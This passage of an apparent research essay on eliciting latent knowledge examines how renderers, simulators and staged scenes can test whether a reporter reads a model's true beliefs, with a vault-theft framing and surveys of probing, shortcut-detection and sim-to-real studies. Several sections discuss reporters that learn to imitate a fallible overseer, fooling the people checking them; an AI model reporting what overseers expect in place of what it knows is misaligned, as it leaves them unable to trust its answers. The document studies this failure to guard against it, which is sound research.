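Matched pairs of images, in which only the ball has moved, are harder to replace. Someone could move a real ball and film the room again, as long as the event isn't in the past and nothing else changes. An enormous video collection would contain some matched pairs, but recognising them requires knowing everything else that might differ.

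No collection, however large, contains changes that never happen. In one simplified version of Othello, for example, players place tokens next to their own, and trapped tokens keep their colour. No legal game can reach a board where one token's colour has been switched, because the number of moves fixes how many tokens of each colour there are. The rules still determine which moves would be legal on such a board, so a program can grade the edit.

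On these impossible boards, the inverse map, which overwrites the model's features with features predicted from the board, had an Edit Index of −0.03. Brodjian and colleagues also tried swapping the colours of two tokens, one of each colour, which sometimes gives a board that a real game could reach. On reachable boards, the inverse map scored +0.88. An experimenter who had only records of real games could run only this easier test, and would probably conclude that the map reliably controls the model's board.

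The researchers partly fixed the failure by refitting the map using only positions after move 20, which raised its score on single-token edits at that point to +0.86. But without the program's answers, they would have had no reason to refit it. This matters for the vault because its owners want to evaluate plans that nobody has carried out.

Because the distribution of scenes is known, a model's prediction error can be compared with the lowest possible error. In two versions of Rayworld with discs of the same size, the model that received 128 rays had a mean squared error of 0.00094, where the lowest possible was about 0.00075. The model that received five rays had an error of 0.00705, where the lowest possible was about 0.00686. Both models were therefore about 0.00019 above the minimum, even though the five-ray model's error was more than seven times as large. The uncertainty for the five-ray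 model is nearly as large as its 0.00019 gap.

To estimate the lowest possible error, Brodjian and colleagues sampled many starting positions and velocities from the same distribution as the program that generated the scenes. They discarded each one as soon as it failed to reproduce an observed frame, then averaged the next frames produced by the rest. With real video, an experimenter can only train better models and see whether the error falls. More data and larger networks should bring the error close to the minimum, but the experimenter won't know how close.

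### When the truth chooses the settings

Methods for reading or editing a model usually have settings, such as which layer to use. For Rayworld's numerical coordinates, Brodjian and colleagues tried pseudoinverse injection at nine places in the network with 16 step sizes each, for 144 settings in total. They tried 50 settings for gradient steering and nine for the inverse map. For each method, they reported the setting with the highest Edit Index among those that made the whole forecast no worse than it was without an edit. Both measures come from comparison with the simulator.

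The winning setting may just have been lucky. Suppose a method has ten settings, and each answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a fair coin. On 20 test scenes, there is a 45% chance that at least one setting gets 14 or more right, an apparent accuracy of at least 70%. Testing the winning setting on new scenes would reveal that it was only guessing.

Brodjian and colleagues made this check by choosing settings on separate edits. They got the same setting in 87% of cases, and no score changed by more than 0.1, so luck explains little of their results. But the separate edits also came from the simulator, so the check shows that the choice works on new simulated edits, not that anyone could have made it without a simulator.

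To see the difference, suppose a reporter can read the predictor's features at any of ten layers, and the question is whether there is a ball in the room. On the easy scenes, the overseer's labels are correct. The hard scenes contain hidden balls and painted boards in equal numbers, and the overseer is wrong about all of them.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
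| Accuracy on easy scenes (%) | 90 | 92 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| Accuracy on hard scenes (%) | 50 | 50 | 52 | 60 | 75 | 92 | 70 | 40 | 15 | 10 |

An experimenter with the renderer's record picks layer 6 and reports 92% accuracy on hard scenes. Testing on a million new rendered scenes would confirm the figure. Someone with only the overseer's labels picks layer 9, which is best on the easy scenes, and gets 15% on the hard ones. Choosing a layer at random would give 51% on average. In this example, the late layers contain a nearly finished picture of the next frame, which makes it easy for a reporter to learn to answer as the overseer would.

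Testing on more easy scenes would only measure the difference between 99% and 97% more precisely, and so confirm the wrong choice. The 92% is an accurate score for the reporter at layer 6, but without the record nobody would know to use that layer.

Brodjian and colleagues' measurements include a real example of this. Without a simulator to grade edits, an experimenter might choose the layer where a probe reads the scene most accurately, or the layer where the inverse map predicts the features best. The table shows the layer each rule would select for the inverse map and the Edit Index at that layer.

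| Rule for choosing the layer | Othello | Rayworld |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate probe | Layer 8: +0.16 | Layer 8: +0.55 |
| Best prediction of the features | Layer 8: +0.16 | Input: −0.23 |
| Highest Edit Index, using the simulator | Layer 5: +0.81 | Layer 6: +0.59 |

At layer 8 in Othello, the edit also makes the whole forecast's error about three times as large as it is without the edit. An experimenter who tried the probe rule on Rayworld would find it almost as good as using the simulator, and might then trust it on Othello, where it fails.

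Another rule would have worked in Othello. If the inverse map is given the actual board, overwriting the features with its output should change nothing. Brodjian and colleagues found that this kept the forecast's error low only at layers 4 and 5, where edits also succeed. The test needs true descriptions of ordinary boards but no edited boards, so some choices may require much less than a full simulator. It can't guarantee a good choice, because a map might reproduce the present scene and still respond wrongly to a change.

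An experimenter with a renderer can measure how much this matters by choosing settings with a fixed rule that never uses the record of the hard scenes, then reporting the resulting score beside the best one. In the ten-layer example, the two scores would be 15% and 92%. The lower one is a better estimate of what someone without a renderer would get. The same applies to choosing between methods. If researchers try twenty kinds of reporter and publish the one that matches the record best, they have used the renderer to select it, even if its training never involved the record.

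### Variables missing from the list

A renderer's list of variables, z, is complete because nothing else can change the image. This helps the experimenter interpret whatever z fails to explain. Suppose a flexible regression from z to a model's features explains 70% of their variance on new scenes. The features are a function of the image, which is a function of z, so the remaining 30% must be due to error in the regression.

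With photographs, the missing 30% might come from a variable that nobody listed. Kutluozen and colleagues define reverse predictivity for a chosen list of variables, and their remainder includes both listed variables that the network encodes along a curve and variables that aren't on the list. Even a high score doesn't prove that the list is complete, because a rare event such as a theft contributes very little to the variance.

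The practical danger is that a model relies on something its users don't suspect. For example, a hospital might use a model that estimates children's bone age from hand X-rays without knowing that the model relies on a tag printed on some of the images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether common explanation methods reveal such shortcuts.

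They planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew the right answer, as an experimenter with a renderer would. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty, and trained classifiers on the images. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs.

To confirm that a model relied on a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the model had put in other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of these images moved to the shortcut's class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10% for every shortcut and every class.

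Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark the pixels that affect a model's answer. Concept scores measure how strongly the answer responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. Training-image rankings list the training images that most influenced an answer.

The heatmap results use a similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range of scores across four heatmap methods when the shortcut was a tag, in which case an ideal heatmap marks only the tag.

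| Images | Spurious model's heatmap of a tagged image, compared with the ideal | Normal model's heatmap of a tagged image, compared with the ideal | Spurious and normal models' heatmaps of an untagged image, compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.35–0.75 |
| Knees | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.32–0.66 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.39–0.64 |

A user who already suspects the tag can see the spurious model's heatmap mark the tag in a tagged image. But the normal model's heatmap often marks the tag too, even though that model ignores it. For the dogs, the two scores are nearly the same. All the heatmap methods struggled with the blurred background.

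Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps wouldn't alert an unsuspecting user to the problem if the user looked only at untagged images, but their scores are weak evidence for this. Three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42, so the two models' heatmaps were quite different. Comparing pairs of normal models would show how much of this difference is due to the shortcut.

Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but did not reveal the blur even when they tested for it. The scores for ordinary anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. A user who tested only anatomical concepts would therefore have no reason to suspect a tag.

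Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
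|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, so the explanations may have made them slightly more cautious. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, which most people would not call a rejection. The median fell to 2 only when people had both the warning and the concept scores.

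All three kinds of explanation depend on the user's suspicion. To find the tag, the user has to choose a tagged image for the heatmap, collect tagged images to define the concept, or rank the training images for a tagged example. With a renderer, an experimenter can test every entry of z. Some methods look for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. Adebayo and colleagues expect these methods to find a tag but not a blur.

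Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether explanations contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even when people don't see it. They used the dSprites and 3D Shapes images, and added a small square, a stripe or random noise to one class as the shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier on the explanations from 140 of these models to predict which group a model belonged to, and tested it on the other 60.

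On 3D Shapes, the classifier identified spurious models from their heatmaps with 99% to 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It did almost as well on images that had no shortcut and came from unaffected classes, where Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see no obvious sign of a problem. On the corresponding dSprites images, its accuracy was only 59% to 69% with heatmaps, but 71% to 86% with training-image rankings.

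So the explanations did contain evidence of the shortcuts, but the classifier learned to find that evidence using models that the researchers had already labelled as spurious or normal. Each shortcut also had its own classifier, so these results don't show that a classifier trained on squares would detect a model that relies on stripes.

There is also reason to doubt that the classifier relied on an explanation of the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues constructed ideal heatmaps, which mark the stripe when a model uses it and the object's shape otherwise. On images from unaffected classes, both groups of models should be using the shape, so the classifier's accuracy with these heatmaps was only 49%. Its much higher accuracy with real heatmaps must come from some other trace of training. The shortcut may have changed how the models process every image, as the researchers suggest, or the classifier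 may have picked up a side effect of training on altered images.

More photographs can sometimes expose a missing variable. If the bone-age model moves to a hospital that prints no tags, its accuracy may drop, and doctors who check its answers will notice. But in the vault, the missing variable might matter only in scenes where nobody can check the answer.

### What the easy cases leave open

The losses that unlimited data can't repair mostly involve scenes that nobody can label correctly. The overseer's answer matches the true answer on every easy scene, so even infinitely many labels for easy scenes can't guarantee the right answers to hard ones.

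This argument rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible rule, so learning is still possible. Two rules can agree on every labelled photograph of a cat or dog and disagree about the next one, yet image classifiers work well because training favours some rules over others and new photographs of cats resemble the old ones. Here, however, hard scenes differ systematically from easy ones, and the overseer's rule may be just as simple as the true one.

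A longer argument tries to show that even a modest guarantee would be too good to be true. Imagine an automatic method that takes a predictor and a finite set of easy cases with correct labels. The reporter it returns never answers yes when the true answer is no, though it may wrongly answer no. It also correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. The experimenter could then do the following:

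1. Run the method on the easy cases to get a reporter.
2. Add every case in which the reporter answers yes to the easy set. These labels are correct, since the reporter is never wrong when it answers yes.
3. Train a new predictor, perhaps on data from different sensors, and run the method again on the larger set.
4. Repeat, and answer yes whenever any reporter so far would answer yes.

If the experimenter can always find a suitable predictor, this process can stop only when no cases are left to add. A finite set of easy labels would then settle every question, even those where people would first have to decide what their words mean.

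For example, suppose a plan would replace everything in a room with its mirror image, down to the molecules. A diamond would be as good as before, but a dog that looked healthy would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. Whether something is "unharmed" by the reversal depends on what people value about it. Labels for ordinary scenes seem to contain no information about this, so according to this argument, no method can offer both guarantees. The argument is informal, not a proof, and there are several objections to it.

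A reporter can keep improving without ever handling the interesting cases. Suppose it can handle a video with one blank frame added at the end, the next reporter can handle two blank frames, the one after that three, and so on. Each reporter handles new cases, but none handles the hidden ball. The assumption that a suitable predictor always exists is also very strong. For a large enough set of cases, it nearly amounts to assuming that the problem has a solution.

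Another objection is that retraining a reporter on its own answers can't settle a case that the labels and predictors leave open, because those answers add no information to the data that produced them. This is true, but the repeated steps might just be a slow way to work out what the original data imply. New sensors can add information about the world, such as whether there is something behind the cube, but not about what a person means by "unharmed".

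Small errors would also accumulate. If each round has a 99% chance of adding only correct labels, and the rounds are independent, the chance that all the labels are still correct after 100 rounds is 37%. The experimenter could train several reporters and keep only the answers they agree on. That helps if their mistakes are independent, but reporters trained on the same overseer's labels may all learn to imitate the overseer.

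The most useful practical objection is that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. It could output "unclear" when a concept stops applying, and the vault's owners could use only plans that get a definite yes. Many hard scenes, such as one with a hidden ball, have clear answers that people can't see. A reporter that answered those correctly would solve much of the problem without having to determine whether a mirror-image dog is unharmed.

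It is hard to train the reporter to extend a concept only as far as it should. It should treat a rotated dog like any other dog but not a mirrored one, and the difference isn't obvious from the geometry. An experimenter could use a renderer to test a simple version of this by gradually changing the ball into a cube and asking people whether it is still a ball. A reporter trained only on ordinary balls and cubes should answer "unclear" over roughly the range where people stop agreeing, but still give a definite answer about an ordinary ball that the overseer can't see.

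## Evidence from photographs and from changed renderers

Nobody can test premise 6 on the vault, but experimenters can test weaker versions of it by moving from rendered scenes to photographs, or from one way of drawing a scene to another. Either the model or the method might still work after such a move. Suppose a vision model has learned from ordinary video, and an experimenter fits a probe to its features using a ball's recorded positions in rendered scenes. If the probe works, the model has transferred, because its features are useful for images unlike those it trained on. But the experimenter needed the renderer's record to fit the probe, and the vault's owners won't have one.

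Premise 6 concerns the method for finding a translation and deciding whether to trust it. To test this method, an experimenter would develop it on rendered scenes, fix all its settings, apply it to photographs without using their true labels, and only then check the answers by independent means. Most of the published evidence is about models rather than the method.

### Faces with forty labels

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs that annotators labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is smiling or wearing glasses. Kutluozen and colleagues ran two pretrained networks on 20,000 of these photographs and again measured how much of each network's variance a list of variables explains. Each table cell gives the pretrained network's score, then the average score for networks with random weights.

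| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16, summary features | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.170 / 0.067 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| DINOv3-B/16, averaged patches | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.245 / 0.090 | 0.36 / 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.41 / 0.12 | 0.192 / 0.106 | 0.28 / 0.11 |

The results for photographs look very similar to those for the cartoon scenes of SVG-World, where DINOv3 reached 0.35 of its ceiling and its random version 0.05. Part of the similarity comes from dividing by the ceiling. The random networks' features vary in only a few directions, which puts their ceilings at 0.98 or higher, while the pretrained ceilings are between 0.61 and 0.69. Before the division, the attributes explain 2.5 times as much variance in DINOv3's summary features as in the random version's, compared with about ten times as much on SVG-World. The CelebA comparison also has no raw-pixel control,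 and raw pixels beat DINOv3 on SVG-World.

The same measuring procedure separates trained networks from untrained ones on both photographs and SVG-World, which is weak evidence that a method transfers from one to the other. On the simpler dSprites and 3D Shapes images, it often ranked untrained networks above trained ones. Scenes with several figures may therefore be a better test of a method meant for photographs than images of a single object on a plain background.

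People still supplied the list of variables, and they labelled the same photographs that the networks received. The record used for scoring therefore consists of the overseer's own judgments, so a reporter that copied the annotators' mistakes would receive a perfect score. Kutluozen and colleagues note that open scenes without a specified list remain untested.

Annotation also makes the forward scores hard to interpret. Suppose half the photographs have some attribute, and annotators get 10% of the labels wrong at random. Even a probe given the true values couldn't achieve an R² above 0.64 against those labels. If only one photograph in twenty has the attribute, the limit falls to 0.25. A forward R² of 0.4 could therefore come from a poor representation, noisy labels or both. One of the 40 attributes, "attractive", has no true value to recover.

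### Photographs with a record

A photograph can have a true record if a machine arranges the scene. Gondal and colleagues did this in 2019 for MPI3D, where a robot arm moved objects in front of a camera and the experimenters controlled factors including each object's shape, colour, size and position. They also made simple and realistic renderings of the same set-up. They found that models trained on the renderings transferred poorly to the photographs, but that the renderings were useful for choosing models and settings for them.

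The second finding is more relevant to premise 6, because choosing settings is part of a method. It is encouraging, but it concerns disentanglement methods applied to visible properties of a single object. It doesn't show that renderings would help choose a reporter for facts that people get wrong.

Kutluozen and colleagues used only MPI3D's realistic renderings, so their scores can't show what changes between a rendering and a photograph. A more direct test would be to fit a probe and choose which layer it reads using the simple renderings, then apply it unchanged to the photographs and compare its predictions with the positions the robot recorded. Repeating this with the realistic renderings in place of the simple ones would show how much the realism of the renderings matters.

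A robot could also stage the two-camera test with real objects, by placing a ball behind a cube or standing a painted board in front of the camera. This would be slow and would only cover facts that someone knows how to arrange, but it would test a reporter on photographs of the kind of scene the overseer gets wrong.

### The same scene drawn differently

Changing only the renderer isolates the effect of appearance. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, did this by accident while reproducing LeWorldModel, a model that encodes images as lists of numbers and predicts how an action will change the encoding. A planner uses these predictions to move a dot through a door between two rooms.

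To save computing time, Singh tested three trained versions in a simplified 32-pixel copy of the rooms. The copy looked almost the same as the original, except that the border was different and the door was narrower and higher. The planner did worse than random actions.

The failure came from the way the simplified copy drew its images. When Singh kept the original motion and changed only the renderer, the failure recurred almost exactly. A typical image from the simplified copy had an encoding 61.03 units from that of the nearest training image, while training images were typically 2.43 units from their nearest neighbours. Training scenes redrawn with the original renderer typically had encodings 0.01 units from those of the images they copied.

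The R² of a probe for the dot's position stayed at 0.99 because the probe was scored on images from the original rooms, so the score did not reveal that the model had failed to transfer. The failure is in the model, but it would also mislead anyone who trusted a reporter because of its probe score.

Singh now measures how far the features of the test images are from those of the training images before every evaluation, and reports no success rate if the distance is too large. The check needs no labels, so it could also work on photographs. It would be less useful in the vault, where a good fake is meant to look like an ordinary scene, so its features might be close to those of training images even when the overseer is wrong.

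In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied models that take two video frames and infer a code for the action between them. Their test scenes show simulated figures that hop, run or walk in front of ordinary video footage. They rendered the same motions from the same camera path in three ways: with the usual appearance, with a new background video, and with both the new background and a recoloured figure.

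One test measured how far a frame's features moved between two drawings of it, as a percentage of the distance between randomly chosen frames. A second test searched other videos, drawn with a new background, for the frame with the most similar features. A match counted as correct if its pose was among the 1% closest to the original frame's, so random guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

| Model | Change with a new background | Change with a recoloured figure | Correct pose found |
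|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO, predicts pixels | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| LAOM, predicts learned features | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| MaskLAM, reconstructs only the figure | 13% | 9% | 49% |
| Agent-State LAM, trained to tell nearby frames apart | 4% | 1% | 63% |

LAPO's features hardly change when the figure is recoloured because they mostly reflect the background video, which stays the same in that comparison. Their stability doesn't show that they capture the figure's pose well, so it is poor evidence that a translation will carry over.

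The features of damaged real videos can also stay close to the originals while a classifier using them performs poorly. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, blanked out random blocks of videos of people handling objects. The features of one encoder, VideoPrism, kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the originals, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, but a classifier using those features identified the action only 2.7% of the time. The features of another encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, changed more, yet their classifier was right 46.1% of the time. VideoPrism's accuracy was already low, at about 21%, on a similar set of undamaged videos.

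These experiments compare models, but testing whether a probe fitted in one setting works in another is closer to what a reporter has to do. On SVG-World, the correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65 when the drawing style changed. With cartoon faces, Kutluozen and colleagues fitted a probe to a limited range of face sizes and tested it outside that range. It explained 96% of the variance with DINOv3 and 20% with a random network. The same kind of test on skin hue failed for both networks, with a negative R², so success on size doesn't show that a probe will also work on colour.

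### From real video to a simulated object

Alrasheed and colleagues worked in the other direction, giving scenes from a simulated robot workshop to four encoders trained on real video. They fitted linear probes to the simulator's record of where the robot's hand and the object were.

| What the probe receives | Error for the object (mm) | Error for the hand (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, always answers the average position | 189.0 | 210.5 |
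| Raw pixels | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| Features from VideoPrism | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| Features from VideoMAEv2 | 18.3 | 18.4 |
| Features from V-JEPA 2.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| Features from V-JEPA 2 | 9.8 | 11.4 |

Models trained without any of these simulated scenes still keep enough information to locate an object to within one or two centimetres. Alrasheed and colleagues describe this as a validation check, not a finding. It can't count as evidence for premise 6, because they used the true positions to fit the probes. It also lacks a comparison with random networks, which sometimes support accurate probes too.

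They then trained a small predictor on each encoder's features and used it to plan the robot's movements. This comes closer to moving a reporter, because the predictor has to work with the features the encoder produces from degraded images. With V-JEPA 2, the planner succeeded in 97% of episodes on clean images but only 27% when heavy snow was drawn over them, although the robot and the task were the same. V-JEPA 2.1 was more robust, with the success rate falling from 98% to 47%.

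### When the ranking changes

A rendered benchmark could be useful even if its scores don't carry over to real scenes, as long as the best method on rendered scenes is also the best on real ones. Xie and colleagues provide a partial test, because they tried the same additions to training on simulated figures and on six collections of real robot video. Their methods are for training models rather than interpreting them, but the results can still be used to check whether the ranking of methods carries over.

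The table gives the error of a linear probe that predicts actions from the inferred codes. Hopper and walker are simulated figures, and Bridge and UR5 are collections of real robot data. The simulated and real columns use different scales and different starting models, so only comparisons within a column are valid.

| Added to training | Hopper | Walker | Bridge | UR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.70 | 5.49 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
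| Match changes in V-JEPA 2's features | 3.16 | 7.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Predict the movement of pixels | 2.35 | 3.06 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Agent-State LAM | 1.14 | 2.37 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Agent-State LAM is the best of the four methods in simulation and the best or close to it on real video, so the simulated test was a good guide for this method. Matching V-JEPA 2's features nearly halves the error on Bridge and gives the lowest error on UR5, but someone choosing methods by simulation would have discarded it because it is the worst of the four on both simulated figures.

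Xie and colleagues found a likely reason for the reversal. In the simulated scenes, the background video fills most of the frame, and a linear probe on the changes in V-JEPA 2's features recovered nothing about the figure's action. On real video, the same kind of probe explained 40% of the variance in the robot's movement on Bridge and 71% on UR5. They also gave this addition a larger weight on real video, but that doesn't explain the reversal, because the larger weight made the hopper error even worse.

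The simulation was harder than reality in this respect. A renderer can therefore cause a useful method to fail, as well as a poor one to pass. An experimenter could reduce both risks by varying the background, camera and objects, and checking whether the ranking of methods stays the same.

Results can also change when only the model changes. Singh tested a published prediction that planners like LeWorldModel's do poorly on goals behind a wall because they treat places with similar encodings as easy to reach. The test used 110 pairs of goals at matched distances, with one goal in the dot's room and the other across the wall.

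| Model and set-up | Goals reached in the same room | Goals reached across the wall |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 79.1% | 40.0% |
| First model, with the scale of its actions corrected | 74.5% | 61.8% |
| Second model, trained on corrected data | 14.5% | 20.9% |

The first result was highly significant, and Singh had fixed the design and the list of episodes in advance. But the effect shrank once the planner's actions were scaled correctly, and it disappeared with the second model. The second model did badly on both kinds of goal, which might hide a real difference. The experiment is a reason to test an ontology identification reporter on many predictors before drawing conclusions from its success on one, even if they all learned from the same renderer.

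### Substitutes for the record

Instruments can measure some variables in real scenes. The robot collections include the position of the robot's hand, so Xie and colleagues could repeat their search for matching poses on real video. On the RT-1 collection, Agent-State LAM found a frame with the same recorded arm state for 35.0% of frames, compared with 9.0% for its input features. Two arm states counted as the same if the hand positions were among the closest 1% and the gripper was open in both frames or closed in both. These records don't show whether the hand is holding a particular object, such as a pepper.

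Software can replace some instruments. MaskLAM needs an outline of the moving figure, and Xie and colleagues produced these outlines with SAM 2.1, a network that traces objects in video. The outlines' overlap with the simulator's exact ones (shared area divided by combined area) was between 0.79 and 0.85. Automatic repairs to implausible outlines cut MaskLAM's error on the hopper from 3.61 to 2.41. Real video has no exact outlines to compare with, so trusting the software there assumes that a result from simulation carries over.

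The experimenter could hide a camera behind the cube to record what the overseer can't see, and use its footage only to grade the reporter's answers. This provides ground truth about a real hidden ball. Keeping the footage out of all training also prevents the reporter from learning to imitate whoever watches that camera. The method fails if a thief could fool the hidden camera too.

Experimenters can also plant facts in real photographs, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags on X-rays. But they then have a record of only the facts they planted, and a tag printed in one corner may be much easier to find in a model than a fact the model learned from thousands of varied scenes.

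Some changes to real video have a known effect on the correct answer. For example, reversing a video of someone pushing a cup from left to right makes it look like someone pulling it from right to left. Alrasheed and colleagues reversed videos and checked whether a classifier's answer switched to the opposite action. Their score combined how often the answer switched with how much the features changed. The V-JEPA encoders scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism. Reversal replaces one of the renderer's matched pairs, but few questions have such a convenient rule, and reversing a video of a theft doesn't show where the diamond is.

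A learned simulator looks like the most general substitute, because it can render scenes that never happened. Xie and colleagues used the Cosmos video-generating models to check actions inferred from real video. They translated each inferred action into a robot command, gave the simulator the commands and the first frame, and compared the generated arm's path with the real one. On RT-1, the accuracy score was 86.9 for the true commands, 53.3 for Agent-State LAM's actions, and 21.6 for commands taken from a different video.

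The two reference scores are needed to tell whether a low score for an inferred action could be due to the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the true commands should reproduce the real path, so their shortfall from 100 estimates the error from the simulator and from measuring the path. But the true commands exist only for movements that a robot has made, so this check isn't available for a plan that no robot has carried out.

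Experimenters also have to interpret the simulator when it draws something hidden. If one asks it to show the room from behind the cube and a ball appears, the simulator may have inferred the ball from a shadow, or it may have drawn one because rooms in its training videos often contained balls. Finding out which happened is another case of eliciting latent knowledge.

### An X-ray and an old photograph

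In medical imaging, the truth is measured for only some patients. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with chest X-rays, 60 have a tumour. Doctors suspect a tumour in 150 patients, 50 of them correctly, and take tissue samples from all 150. A reporter that copies the doctors' suspicions would be right about only a third of these 150 patients, so comparing its answers with the tissue results would reveal the copying.

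The ten tumours that the doctors missed are among the other 850 patients, who had no samples taken. For those patients, we can't use the record to distinguish an honest reporter from one that copies the doctors. This is like running the two-camera test with painted boards but no hidden balls. CT scans, which image the body in slices, could find some of the missed tumours, but scanning 100 of the 850 patients at random would find only about one. Waiting to see who becomes ill would reveal others, although some of those tumours may have started after the X-ray.

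CT scans can also be used to build a renderer for real bodies. A program can calculate the X-ray image that a scanned body would produce, then add an artificial tumour to the scan and calculate the image again, giving a matched pair with a known difference. But the scan only records how dense each part of the body is, so someone still has to decide which dense patches are tumours and whether the artificial ones resemble those that doctors miss.

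An old street photograph has almost none of this. Suppose a model infers from a shadow that somebody was standing behind a cart in 1900. Annotators have only the same photograph, no other instrument recorded the street, and there is probably no second view from that moment. An experimenter could paint out the shadow and see whether the model's answer changes, but this would test whether the answer depends on the shadow, not whether anyone was there. A learned simulator could fill in the space behind the cart, but the result would only be a guess.

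The experimenter could park a similar cart in a street today, have someone stand behind it, and test the reporter on new photographs with a known answer. Success would be a reason to trust the reporter's answer about 1900 if its errors depend on things both scenes share, such as how shadows fall, but a much weaker one if the old camera or the faded print changes the model's features. The vault's owners are in a better position after a theft, because they can search the room. When they judge a plan before carrying it out, there is no result to inspect yet, so they have to rely on the same kind of comparison with scenes they have already checked.
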